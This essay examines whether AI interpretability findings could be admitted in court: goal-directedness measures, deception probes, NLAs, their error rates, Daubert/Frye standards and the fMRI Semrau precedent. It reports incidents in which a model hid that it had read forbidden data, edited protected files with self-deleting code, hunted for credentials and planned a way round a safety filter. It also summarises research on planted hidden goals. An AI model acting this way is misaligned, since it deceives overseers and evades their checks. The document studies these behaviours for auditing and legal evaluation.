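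They offer two other readings. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or the name may have led it to prioritise avoiding harm over being helpful. An interpretability finding could help decide between them. If GPT-4's activations represented explosives during the first translation, the first reading would be much weaker.

### Measures of goal-directedness

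Other researchers try to measure how far a system pursues a goal at all. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better one can predict behaviour by assuming a goal than by assuming chance. Imagine a mouse that must go left or right to reach some cheese, and picks the correct side 80 per cent of the time. The best goal-based prediction gives the correct side a probability of 0.8, while a prediction based on chance gives it 0.5. Using natural logarithms, the mouse's score is

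0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19.

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because their behaviour is equally predictable. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. The maximum score also grows with the number of decisions, so a score means little in court unless the expert explains the task and whether the behaviour was directed towards the goal or away from it.

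That measure cannot distinguish a model that is not trying from one that is not able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, handle this by comparing a model with its own abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result its abilities allow − random result)

In one of their tasks, a model must build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gives a slightly different reading each time. If random choices average 15 centimetres, and the model measures well enough to reach 17 but builds only 16, it scores 0.5. Most of the models they tested in spring 2025 fell short of a full score. The models typically took fewer measurements when building a tower than when measuring was their only task.

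Those models are now old, but the method would suit the companion chatbot case. If the chatbot reliably recognises a minor when asked to, but does not do so during a role play, the developer cannot easily argue that it could not have provided the safeguard.

Arghal and colleagues add a test that resembles a defence of honest mistake. They compared the agent's moves with both the real maze and the map they had decoded from its activations. On average, about 58 per cent of its wrong moves would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate, so many of its errors seem to come from a mistaken picture of the maze rather than from not pursuing the goal. Overall, though, the agent's moves fitted the real maze slightly better than the decoded map. The decoded map was evidently an imperfect record of the information the model was using, and an expert who presented it as the model's "honest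 belief" would have to admit that.

### Whether a model can have goals at all

Philosophers disagree about what these tests detect. Interpretivists ascribe to a system whatever goals best predict its behaviour. Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is a version of this view, and MacDermott and colleagues built their measure on it. For interpretivists, a finding about activations matters only so far as it improves the predictions.

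*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, since several descriptions may predict the same behaviour equally well. A mouse heading for a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Similarly, a chatbot might be trying to keep children talking, to keep everyone talking or to win approval. The problem is less serious in court than in philosophy, because the law usually specifies the result that matters, such as damage to a computer. A judge can ask whether the model's behaviour was organised around that result without deciding which description is true.

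On representational accounts, a goal is a state inside the system that helps cause its actions, so interpretability is the natural way to look for one. Rajcic and Søgaard object that different systems may implement the same goal in entirely different ways, and that part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse that reliably finds cheese may only be looking for something yellow.

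To support the first objection, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and used a classifier to predict each network's task from its weights. The classifier did no better than chance. This result supports a weaker conclusion than the one they draw, because they compared the raw weights of separately trained networks, whereas a probe normally reads activations within one model. But it is a good reason to distrust an expert who builds a deception probe on one model and applies it unchanged to another.

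Others doubt that language models really have beliefs or goals. Williams and colleagues describe the question as highly controversial even for the most advanced models, and Ayres and Balkin deny that AI programs have intentions as humans do. On this view, "the model wanted to keep her talking" is a figure of speech.

Most legal uses of a finding do not depend on which of the three views is right. Claims about a safer design or causation concern how a product works, whatever a judge thinks of machine minds. A company that was told in a report that its agent "wants" to escape its tests was warned, even if "wants" was a metaphor.

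The philosophy matters most when a claimant wants a court to accept the model's state in place of a person's, as in the fraud claim where no employee knew that the statement was false. A judge who follows Dennett could accept the substitution if treating the model as knowing the truth predicts its behaviour well. A judge who holds a representational view would want proof that the model used the information and treated it as true. A judge who thinks models have no beliefs would have nothing to attribute to the company, and the claimant would have to rely on a rule that ascribes intent without proof of it, such as the one Ayres and Balkin propose.

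### Claude Mythos Preview and the word "aware"

The best-known claims that a model internally registered that it was breaking rules are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report it published in April with Claude Mythos Preview. In rare cases, early versions of the model broke a rule and then hid it. Anthropic reports that features associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion were active at the time, and concludes that these versions were "aware their actions were deceptive." The features are evidence that information about concealment can be decoded from the model's activations, but calling the model "aware" implies at least that it treated the deception as a fact.

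In one case, a model had been told not to read certain database records, but a search it wrote was too broad and returned the answer to its task. The model submitted that answer without disclosing where it came from, and widened the margin of error so that the result would not look suspicious. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, but features for cheating became active once the answer appeared. This timing supports the view that the search was accidental but the concealment was deliberate. The strongest evidence of concealment is still in the transcript, where the model wrote that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight," so a lawyer could argue concealment without the interpretability findings.

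In another case, the model gave itself permission to edit files it was not allowed to change, using code that deleted itself afterwards. A comment in the code gave an innocent-sounding reason for the deletion, so the interpretability evidence matters more here. Features for strategic manipulation were active during the clean-up, and an activation verbaliser, which like an NLA describes activations in words, produced the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection." Anthropic warns that this tool can invent details and trusts it mainly when the same concept keeps recurring. Anthropic reports no steering experiment on either cover-up. A cautious lawyer would therefore say that features responding to concealment were active while the model wrote the code that removed the evidence.

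The report contains steering results for a different episode, in which the model searched a computer's memory for credentials it had not been given. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. Strengthening the feature reduced the searching because the model became more likely to refuse the task as unsafe. Suppressing it also reduced the searching, because the model then did the task by ordinary means. The experiment shows that the model used the representation, but a stronger signal could mean a less determined model, the opposite of what a prosecutor might argue. Anthropic thinks the feature encodes both the idea of the forbidden act and a sense that it is bad.

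A model can also recognise that an act gets round a rule without regarding the act as wrong. In another episode, a safety filter stopped the model from adding a risky setting to a script, and the model planned a way round the filter. Features for policy violation and secrecy were active, but the verbaliser described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the evasion but did not show that the model thought evasion was wrong.

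Press coverage was less careful. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes a task in which the model had to delete files but had no tool for deleting them. The model emptied the files instead, while a feature that researchers had labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. Transformer wrote that the model "did the action it perceived as shameful anyway." The tool was missing because of a bug, and emptying the files was a valid solution. The finding supports only the claim that a feature with that label was active. The headline also generalizes about the model from a few episodes in early versions, although the article notes that the final version seems better behaved.

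Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish the user's task by unwanted means, not pursuing a hidden goal of its own. Its monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its coding tool. This is good evidence against a standing goal of deceiving people, but it does not rule out that the model would deceive them when a task seems to require it.

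The report's findings about test awareness establish more than those about the cover-ups. When researchers suppressed an early version's representations of being tested, it became moderately more willing to help with misuse, while its scores for deception and seeking power hardly changed. The model was therefore using those representations, at least for some kinds of conduct. In two episodes, including the one with the false "no macro" variable, the verbaliser suggested that the model was thinking about a grader, but Anthropic states that it did not test whether this affected what the model did.

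The report also calls some of the model's actions "reckless," which a footnote defines as loose shorthand for ignoring obvious or stated safety limits. The word generally implies nothing about the model's internal assessment of risk. Recklessness under the Model Penal Code requires conscious disregard of the risk, so the word alone is not an admission of recklessness in that sense, though a claimant might be tempted to quote it as one.

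## Measuring how often the methods are wrong

To measure how often the methods are wrong, researchers need cases where they already know the answer. They usually create these cases by training a model to lie or pursue a hidden goal, then check whether a method detects it. Claude Mythos Preview's cover-ups cannot be used this way because nobody has a separate record of what the model represented during them. The test results matter in court partly because a judge may ask for a method's error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence.

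### Finding a planted goal

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the automated systems that grade a model's answers during training, even by exploiting their mistakes. They first trained it on invented documents describing these mistakes, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of the mistakes and to conceal its goal. The model also exploited others that it had seen only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general goal and not just a set of habits.

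Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only chat with the model, as a customer would, and did not find it. The successful teams used adversarial prompts and searches of the training data as well as sparse autoencoders, so the result does not show what interpretability could have found by itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later had AI agents investigate the same model. Agents with an NLA found the cause of its misbehaviour more often than agents without one, and they could find it without the training data, which earlier researchers had not managed.

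A single model is a small sample, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56, made by planting each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, in four different ways. An investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined every model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses. Using conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent by having another model write many text openings for the target to complete, and it did not read any activations.

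Tools that read or altered activations did less well. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the weaker training against confessing, they raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they made the agent slightly worse. Sparse autoencoders helped in particular cases, such as a model that was quietly hostile to AI regulation, where they raised the agent's successes from 1 run in 16 to 8, though two text-only tools reached 15.

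Steering the models towards honesty reduced success the most, to 22.3 per cent. The steered models often confessed to misconduct they had not been trained to commit, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. If a lawyer offers a "confession" from a steered model as evidence, the other side will probably cite this result.

Every model in *AuditBench* had a planted behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any of the investigator's ten guesses was right. The success rates therefore show how often an investigator misses a real problem, but not how often one reports a problem in a model that has none, which a court would also need to know.

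### Goals that nobody planted

A method that finds planted goals may not find goals that arose in ordinary training. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that each quirk was about equally strong in every version. The interpretability tools still found the same quirk much more easily in some versions than in others. The quirk was often hardest to detect when the researchers had blended it into the model's original training data, which is probably closest to how an unintended goal would arise.

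*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Narrow training leaves traces that look out of place. For instance, if a model has learned to guard a secret word, its activations may represent that word when nothing in the conversation mentions it. But natural behaviours are usually caused by something in the prompt, so nothing looks out of place.

The researchers also tested this on behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, when asked to explain some code, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. They collected many such experiments and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given edit would change the model's behaviour. Opus did no better with NLAs, sparse autoencoders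 or activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations) than with the transcript alone. The same was true of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour. A claimant trying to prove why a chatbot gave a harmful reply would therefore do better to edit the conversation and run it again than to read a description of the activations.

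The experiment did not test steering, because altering the model would have been too close to running the experiment that Opus had to predict. It also covered only behaviours that a clean edit can explain. No such edit can settle whether a model silently suspected that it was being tested, so interpretability is most needed in such cases. Karvonen and colleagues think their result is a bad sign for those cases too.

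### Deception probes on new kinds of lies

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report the strongest results for deception probes in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They had Llama 3.3 70B process simple facts under instructions to be honest or dishonest, and trained a probe to distinguish the two conditions. They then tested the probe on more realistic deception, such as a trading agent hiding its use of inside information. At a threshold where it flagged 1 per cent of ordinary chat, the probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive responses.

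Its AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at a strict threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsified work with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8 per cent of cases when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2 per cent of neutral turns, but only 18.9 per cent when the threshold allowed 1 per cent.

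That probe's results are also easy for lawyers to misread, because the researchers replayed transcripts from Gemini through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read GLM's activations. The probe can help identify transcripts in which an agent falsified its work, but it is not evidence of what Gemini represented at the time.

Researchers use held-out tests to check whether a probe works on examples it has not seen. These tests are much harder to pass when they hold out a whole kind of lie instead of some examples from the same collection. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test on ten collections of honest and deceptive answers from Gemma 2 9B. Probes trained and tested on the same collection scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. A probe like Goldowsky-Dill's, trained only on simple facts, averaged 0.689. It scored 0.374 on one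 collection, which means it tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

They also trained 2,000 probes in different ways and found that the wording of the honest and dishonest instructions accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in performance. Picking the best wording for each collection after seeing the results raised the average to 0.797. If an expert witness relies on a probe like this, the other side should ask how many wordings the expert tried.

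*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) tested lie detectors, including both probes and text-only methods, on lies told for different reasons. The detectors systematically missed some kinds of lies, especially those that a reader could not identify from the transcript alone. A court would most want to examine the model's internals in those cases.

In July 2026, 19 teams competed to build the best lie detector for open models. EleutherAI, a research group that led for most of the month, later tested five of its probes on many different deception datasets. Each probe worked very well on some datasets but scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies on at least one other. The group's best detector without access to the model's internals had an average AUROC of 0.926, and adding internal signals raised it only to 0.945.

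A control task checks whether a detector succeeds for the reason its designer thinks. In the original version, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. If the probe learns these meaningless labels almost as well as the real ones, its success on the real labels is better evidence of its ability to memorise than of anything about the model.

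EleutherAI devised a different control for AI judges that read only text. It collected 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, then paired every question with the same reply, that the model did not know the answer. The reply was false for the first 60 and true for the rest, but its wording could not reveal which. Three AI judges still scored between 0.66 and 0.76, apparently by relying on whether they knew the answer themselves rather than by reading the model's state.

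### The shortage of certain lies

All these error rates depend on correctly labelled examples. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers do not yet have enough examples of strategic deception that they can label with confidence. By strategic deception they mean systematically trying to cause a false belief to achieve something. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be deceiving its owner in this sense, or may have learned only that whining opens the door. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be trying to cause a false belief, or may have learned only to give wrong answers when it sees that name.

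Role play makes labelling even harder. In one scenario from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all was well, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. MASK would count the answer as dishonest, although the model was probably writing fiction. A prompt can also change what a model treats as true. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, it stuck to this so firmly that they thought a change of belief described its behaviour more accurately than lying did.

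Similar questions arise about human defendants, since neither an actor speaking a false line nor a person who is sincerely mistaken intends to deceive. Researchers could avoid some of the difficulty by using only cases where the model's chain of thought states a plan to deceive. But a court would have little need for a detector in those cases, and a detector tested only on them might fail when the plan is unwritten.

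A precise error rate from a lie-detection test deserves little trust if experts cannot agree on which answers in the test were lies. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples by asking models a question neutrally, asking again under pressure, and looking for contradictions. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels with full information about each case, about a quarter of them changed. The researchers then trained whole language models, rather than probes, as detectors. These reached an AUROC of 0.95 on familiar kinds of lies but only 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones.

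### Sparse autoencoders and rival explanations

If a named feature of a sparse autoencoder helps to predict something, that is only weak evidence that the model uses a matching concept. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained autoencoders with versions in which one part keeps its random starting values. When researchers used the five most useful features to detect a concept, the partly random versions did only 3 to 8 per cent worse. Szablewski and colleagues got so little valid signal from sparse autoencoders that they left them out of their main results.

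One behaviour may also have several explanations that fit equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logic tasks and kept them small enough to search thoroughly for explanations. They found many different circuits, or parts of a network, that could reproduce the same behaviour, and many ways to interpret a single circuit. Larger models could have many more competing explanations, and nobody can search them thoroughly.

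Opposing experts could therefore offer different accounts of why a model acted as it did, each consistent with the recorded behaviour. The judge should want an experiment for which the two accounts predict different results. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe a good example. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude Haiku 3.5 answered Austin, apparently by first representing Texas. Researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, and the answer changed to Sacramento. If the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, the replacement should not have changed the answer in this way. Even this test leaves some doubt, because the features came from a substitute network that the researchers had trained to imitate the model.

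### Invented content in NLA descriptions

NLAs produce the findings a jury would find easiest to understand, but those findings often include invented details. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) split the descriptions from four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models into single claims and compared each claim with the text the model had been reading. Between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by that text. When a similar NLA they trained described a sentence giving a singer's real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell, it offered three other names instead.

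Some of the 76 to 93 per cent of claims counted as unsupported may still have been true of the model. A model can represent something that its text never mentions, such as a plan or a suspicion, and a correct description of it would count as unsupported. The descriptions also contained a lot of real information. An AI judge shown only a description picked the passage's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time.

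An NLA's description of an activation can mix useful and invented content because training rewards how well the activation can be reconstructed from the description, not the description's accuracy. Šekrst and Geld object that a good reconstruction shows only that the description identifies the activation, not that it explains it. Similarly, a guest can point out a man at a party as "the one with the martini" even if his glass contains water. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved.

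*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar result for a closely related method. That method's descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but simple probes were better at classifying the same activations.

The best support for NLAs comes from cases that researchers confirmed in some other way. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. Following this lead, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found faulty training data in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. However, Karvonen and colleagues found that Opus could guess the cause in this and three other published NLA cases from a description of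 the behaviour alone.

In November, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) published the most recent tests in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, using the small open model Qwen3-8B. The model could usually identify an essay writer's native language more accurately from the NLA's descriptions than from the essay itself, so the descriptions brought out information that the model had but could not report. The NLA did less well on a test closer to a legal question of causation. The researchers marked the right option in 30 multiple-choice questions and a wrong option in the next. When the model got that last question wrong, they removed the mark and asked again to see whether the mark had caused the error. An AI judge then had to determine from the NLA's description whether it had. The judge's score stopped improving early in training, and none of the researchers' changes to the NLA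 raised it much.

Elsewhere, rewarding true claims for a short period at the end of training made NLA descriptions considerably more accurate, but rewarding them throughout training made the descriptions vague. Longer training also made NLAs worse at some auditing tasks. An expert therefore cannot apply one NLA version's error rates to another. As of early December 2026, no known test had established how often NLAs are wrong about the goals of a leading model.

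### What an alarm is worth

A detector with a low error rate can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a developer runs a probe on 100,000 episodes, 100 of which involve deception. If the probe catches 95 per cent of the deceptive episodes and flags 1 per cent of the 99,900 honest ones, it will raise 95 true alarms and 999 false ones. Only about 9 per cent of its alarms would be true.

The other rows of the table use the figures from *AgentDecept*.

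| Deception caught | Honest episodes flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| 56.8% | 2% | 57 | 1,998 | 2.8% |
| 18.9% | 1% | 19 | 999 | 1.9% |

These last two rows are optimistic, because the false positive rates in *AgentDecept* are for single turns and an episode can contain many. If its mistakes were independent, a probe that flags 1 per cent of honest turns would flag about 39 per cent of honest 50-turn episodes.

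False positives are the biggest problem in mass screening, because nearly everything screened is innocent. If Anthropic had run a probe with a 1 per cent false positive rate on the 481 million transcripts it searched in 2026, it would have got about 4.8 million false alarms. A claimant who shows that a company ignored an alarm has therefore not shown much until the court knows how many other alarms looked the same.

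An alarm from the same probe can be far more persuasive about a single episode that was already suspicious. The alarm is 95 times as likely if the model was deceiving as if it was not, a likelihood ratio of 95 ÷ 1. Suppose that, judging from the transcript and server logs alone, the chance of deception is 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 95 gives 95 to 4, so an alarm raises the chance to about 96 per cent.

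The 20 per cent must come from evidence other than the probe. If investigators noticed the episode only because the probe flagged it, and nothing else about it is suspicious, the chance of deception is still about 9 per cent.

An expert should also measure the false positive rate on honest episodes that resemble the disputed one. Developers often measure it on ordinary chat, but a probe may flag an honest agent much more often when the agent is discussing passwords or playing a villain. If the probe flags 30 per cent of honest episodes like the disputed one, the likelihood ratio falls to about 3.2 and the chance of deception to 44 per cent, which is too low even for a civil case. A second probe trained on the same examples adds less evidence than it seems to, because the two will tend to make the same mistakes.

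A defendant might point out that a probe did not flag deception. If the chance of deception was 20 per cent beforehand, that result from the 95 per cent probe would reduce it to about 1 per cent. The same result from the probe in *AgentDecept* at its stricter threshold, which misses four cases in five, would reduce it only to about 17 per cent.

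## Getting the finding admitted in court

In an American jury trial, the judge first decides whether jurors may hear an expert's finding, and the jurors then decide how much to believe it. The party offering an interpretability finding must show that it is relevant, that the expert presenting it is qualified, and that the expert used a reliable method and applied it reliably to the case. The judge can still exclude the finding if it is much more likely to mislead the jurors than to help them. No known ruling applies these tests to a probe or an NLA, so the best guides are the rules themselves and how courts have treated human brain scans.

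### Relevance and purpose

Under Rule 401 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Nearly any finding with a likelihood ratio other than 1 for such a fact meets this standard. For example, a finding that an agent represented a server as someone else's property is relevant to why the agent broke in, but not to what an engineer believed.

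A claimant can offer an interpretability report to prove that a model represented its safeguards as obstacles, or only to prove that executives received a warning. The first purpose requires a reliable method. For the second, the report's accuracy matters much less, and the hearsay rule does not exclude the report, because that rule covers out-of-court statements offered to prove that what they assert is true. A finding too unreliable to prove anything about the model may therefore still reach the jury as proof of what the company had been told. The judge would instruct jurors to consider it only for that purpose, although the company could fairly object that many will assume the warning was correct.

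### Rule 702 after the 2023 amendment

Rule 702 governs expert testimony. Under the current text, in U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces' *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses*, a qualified expert may testify if the party calling the expert shows that each of these is more likely than not:

- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a fact
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data
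- it is the product of reliable principles and methods
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case

An amendment that took effect on 1 December 2023 added the words "more likely than not" to Rule 702. Some lower courts had treated flaws in an expert's method as a question of weight for the jury. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), by the rules committee's reporter, explains that the amendment rejects that approach. A claimant can no longer expect a judge to admit a doubtful probe just because the developer's lawyers can cross-examine the expert about its mistakes.

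The amendment also changed the last requirement, which used to be that the expert "has reliably applied" the method. Judges now look at the opinion itself, so an expert who used a sound method can still fail the requirement by claiming more than the result supports. In its note, quoted by JD Supra, the committee warns forensic experts against claiming "absolute or one hundred percent certainty" when their methods are subjective. An expert who showed only that a probe could separate two sets of conversations would have trouble justifying the opinion that the chatbot "knew" its user was a child.

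Most experienced interpretability researchers would qualify as experts on activations, though not on intent, since Rule 702 accepts knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. In federal criminal cases, Rule 704(b) forbids experts to give an opinion on whether the defendant had the mental state that the crime requires. This would stop an expert from testifying that an accused engineer knew something, but it does not literally stop the expert from testifying that a model "knew" it, because the model is not a defendant. The Supreme Court read the rule narrowly in *Diaz v. United States* (2024), where it let an expert testify that most drug couriers know what they are carrying, because that was not an opinion about Diaz herself.

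### The Daubert factors and the Frye test

Judges assess reliability using factors the Supreme Court set out in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). They consider whether the technique is testable, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, what standards control its use, and whether the relevant field generally accepts it. The list is flexible, and a technique can pass without satisfying every factor.

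| Factor | Deception probe | NLA description |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Anyone with the activations can test it on labelled examples | Others can test how well it reconstructs an activation, but often not whether its words are true |
| Peer review and publication | A large literature, much of it critical | A small literature, nearly all from 2026, including several outside critiques |
| Error rate | Measured for some kinds of lies, and much worse on new kinds | Unknown for the goals of a leading model |
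| Standards | No agreed rules for choosing the examples, layer or threshold | No agreed rules for how many descriptions to collect or which claims to count |
| General acceptance | Accepted for finding information in activations, disputed for identifying lies | Useful for suggesting explanations, disputed as proof of them |

A probe's chances of being admitted depend heavily on what it detects. Researchers can train a probe for "the user is a minor" on conversations with people whose ages they know, so both sides can agree on when it is right. The two sides have no such agreement about a deception probe, because experts dispute which of a model's false answers are lies. A judge could reasonably admit the age probe and exclude the deception probe, even if both used the same mathematics.

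An NLA description is the weakest candidate for admission if a party offers it as a true account of what the model represented, because many of its details may be invented. It can still be useful before trial. For example, an NLA led researchers to the faulty training data behind Claude Opus 4.6's Russian answers. They could testify about the data and leave the description out. Under Rule 703, an expert may rely on inadmissible material if others in the field reasonably would, but normally may reveal it to the jury only if its value in helping jurors assess the opinion substantially outweighs the prejudice.

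Steering is the most likely of these methods to be admitted when the dispute is about causation, because it is an ordinary controlled experiment. The opposing party can repeat it, and nobody has to accept the label that researchers gave the representation.

The expert must use a reliable method and also apply it reliably to the case. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician blamed his lung cancer partly on chemicals called PCBs, and his experts relied on studies of infant mice injected with massive doses. The Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the conclusion. The same objection would apply to an expert who validated a probe on small models with planted goals and then used it to diagnose a leading model in a long role play. It would also apply to an expert who tested a probe on the model's current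 version when an earlier version caused the harm.

Several states, including New York and Illinois, use an older test from *Frye v. United States* (1923), which requires a technique to have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs." The court excluded the results of an early lie detector test, based on changes in blood pressure, that James Frye offered to support his denial of murder. California applies a similar test to new scientific techniques under *People v. Kelly* (1976), so it could matter in the ChatGPT cases there. Much would depend on how the judge defined the field. Interpretability researchers widely accept that probes can recover information from activations, but the philosophers and computer scientists who study whether models have beliefs do not agree that probes can identify them.

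### *United States v. Semrau*

In the nearest precedent, a defendant tried to prove his honesty with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which estimates which parts of the brain are active from changes in blood oxygen. Lorne Semrau, a psychologist, owned two companies that provided psychiatric care in nursing homes. Prosecutors accused him of billing government health programmes for more expensive services than his psychiatrists had recorded. Semrau said he had acted in good faith, and his lawyer contacted Steven Laken, whose company Cephos sold lie detection by fMRI. Laken agreed to test Semrau and testify about the results for free. *United States v. Lorne Semrau* (Stranch, 2012), an opinion from the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Tennessee, describes what followed.

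On 30 December 2009, Laken scanned Semrau twice, for about 16 minutes each time. A screen above Semrau's head showed neutral questions, such as whether it was Tuesday, and questions about the billing. Each billing question came with an instruction to lie or tell the truth. Laken compared the brain activity and concluded that Semrau was "not deceptive" about charging for the more expensive service but "deceptive" about charging separately for a test of involuntary movements. Semrau had complained of being tired, so Laken shortened the questions and scanned him again two weeks later. This time the result on the second topic was "not deceptive." Laken wrote in his report that such a finding was "100% accurate in determining truthfulness from a truthful person."

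Laken's published studies had reported accuracy of between 86 and 97 per cent, but one that used a mock sabotage crime achieved only 71 per cent. He also conceded that the method had "a huge false positive problem." In one study, it correctly identified truthful people only 6 per cent of the time. *More on Semrau* (2012) welcomes the court's recognition that a single accuracy figure is not enough, since a test that catches most liars can still misclassify most honest people.

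According to Stanford Law School's *fMRI Lie Detection Fails Its First Hearing on Reliability*, the trial court accepted that Laken was qualified and that his method was testable and had been published. It still excluded his evidence, and the Sixth Circuit upheld that decision under Rule 702. Laken's subjects had mostly pretended to steal a ring or a watch for a small reward, so nobody knew the error rate for people facing prison over real events years earlier. The subjects were also aged 18 to 50, while Semrau was 63. None of the studies discussed in court had used a third scan to settle a disagreement between the first two, and the trial court wondered whether a fourth scan would have found Semrau deceptive again.

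The Sixth Circuit separately upheld the exclusion under Rule 403, which lets a judge keep out relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweigh its value. Semrau's side had arranged the scans without telling prosecutors, so they could not suggest questions or watch, and Semrau could have withheld a bad result. Laken also could not say whether any particular answer was true, only that the answers were truthful overall. Jurors convicted Semrau of three counts of fraud and acquitted him of nearly all the rest, so even an accurate finding about his overall honesty would have been little help in deciding those three.

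The court still accepted that a more advanced technology, perhaps one "not yet envisioned," might some day pass the Rule 403 test. Day on Torts' *Use of Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* quotes the passage.

### Knowledge and recklessness in brain scans

Iris Vilares and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting the Knowledge–Recklessness Distinction in the Human Brain*, studied something closer to mens rea. They scanned the brains of 40 people who had to decide whether to carry a suitcase through a checkpoint. Sometimes the participants knew that the suitcase contained contraband. At other times they knew only that it might, so anyone who carried it was being reckless by consciously taking a risk. The researchers trained a classifier on the scans and used it to predict whether each participant was in the knowing or the reckless state.

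The researchers reported that it did so "with high accuracy," but the result depended on how large the risks were and how much the participants had been told about them. They presented the work as a proof of principle, and it suggests that the legal line between knowledge and recklessness can correspond to a measurable difference in the brain, at least in a simple game. A court could not use it to find out what a smuggler knew at an airport last year, because nobody scanned the smuggler's brain at the time.

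Researchers could run a similar experiment on an AI agent. They might tell it in some runs that a server certainly belongs to a stranger and in others that there is a one-in-five chance it does, then train a probe to distinguish the two conditions. Unlike the smuggler's brain activity, the agent's activations from the disputed episode can be recomputed, so researchers could apply the probe to the moment the agent logged in. But the result would describe the agent's certainty, so a prosecutor would still have to prove how certain the developer was.

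### How models differ from brains

Deception probes have weaknesses similar to those that got Laken's evidence excluded. Developers often train a probe by instructing the model to be dishonest, much as Laken told Semrau when to lie. The MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience's *fMRI and Lie Detection* reports that many researchers doubt whether following such an instruction counts as lying. It adds that a practised lie may look different in the brain from a new one, and that a false statement based on faulty memory may produce no sign of deception. The lies that a probe's designers produce on demand may likewise differ from the ones a court cares about.

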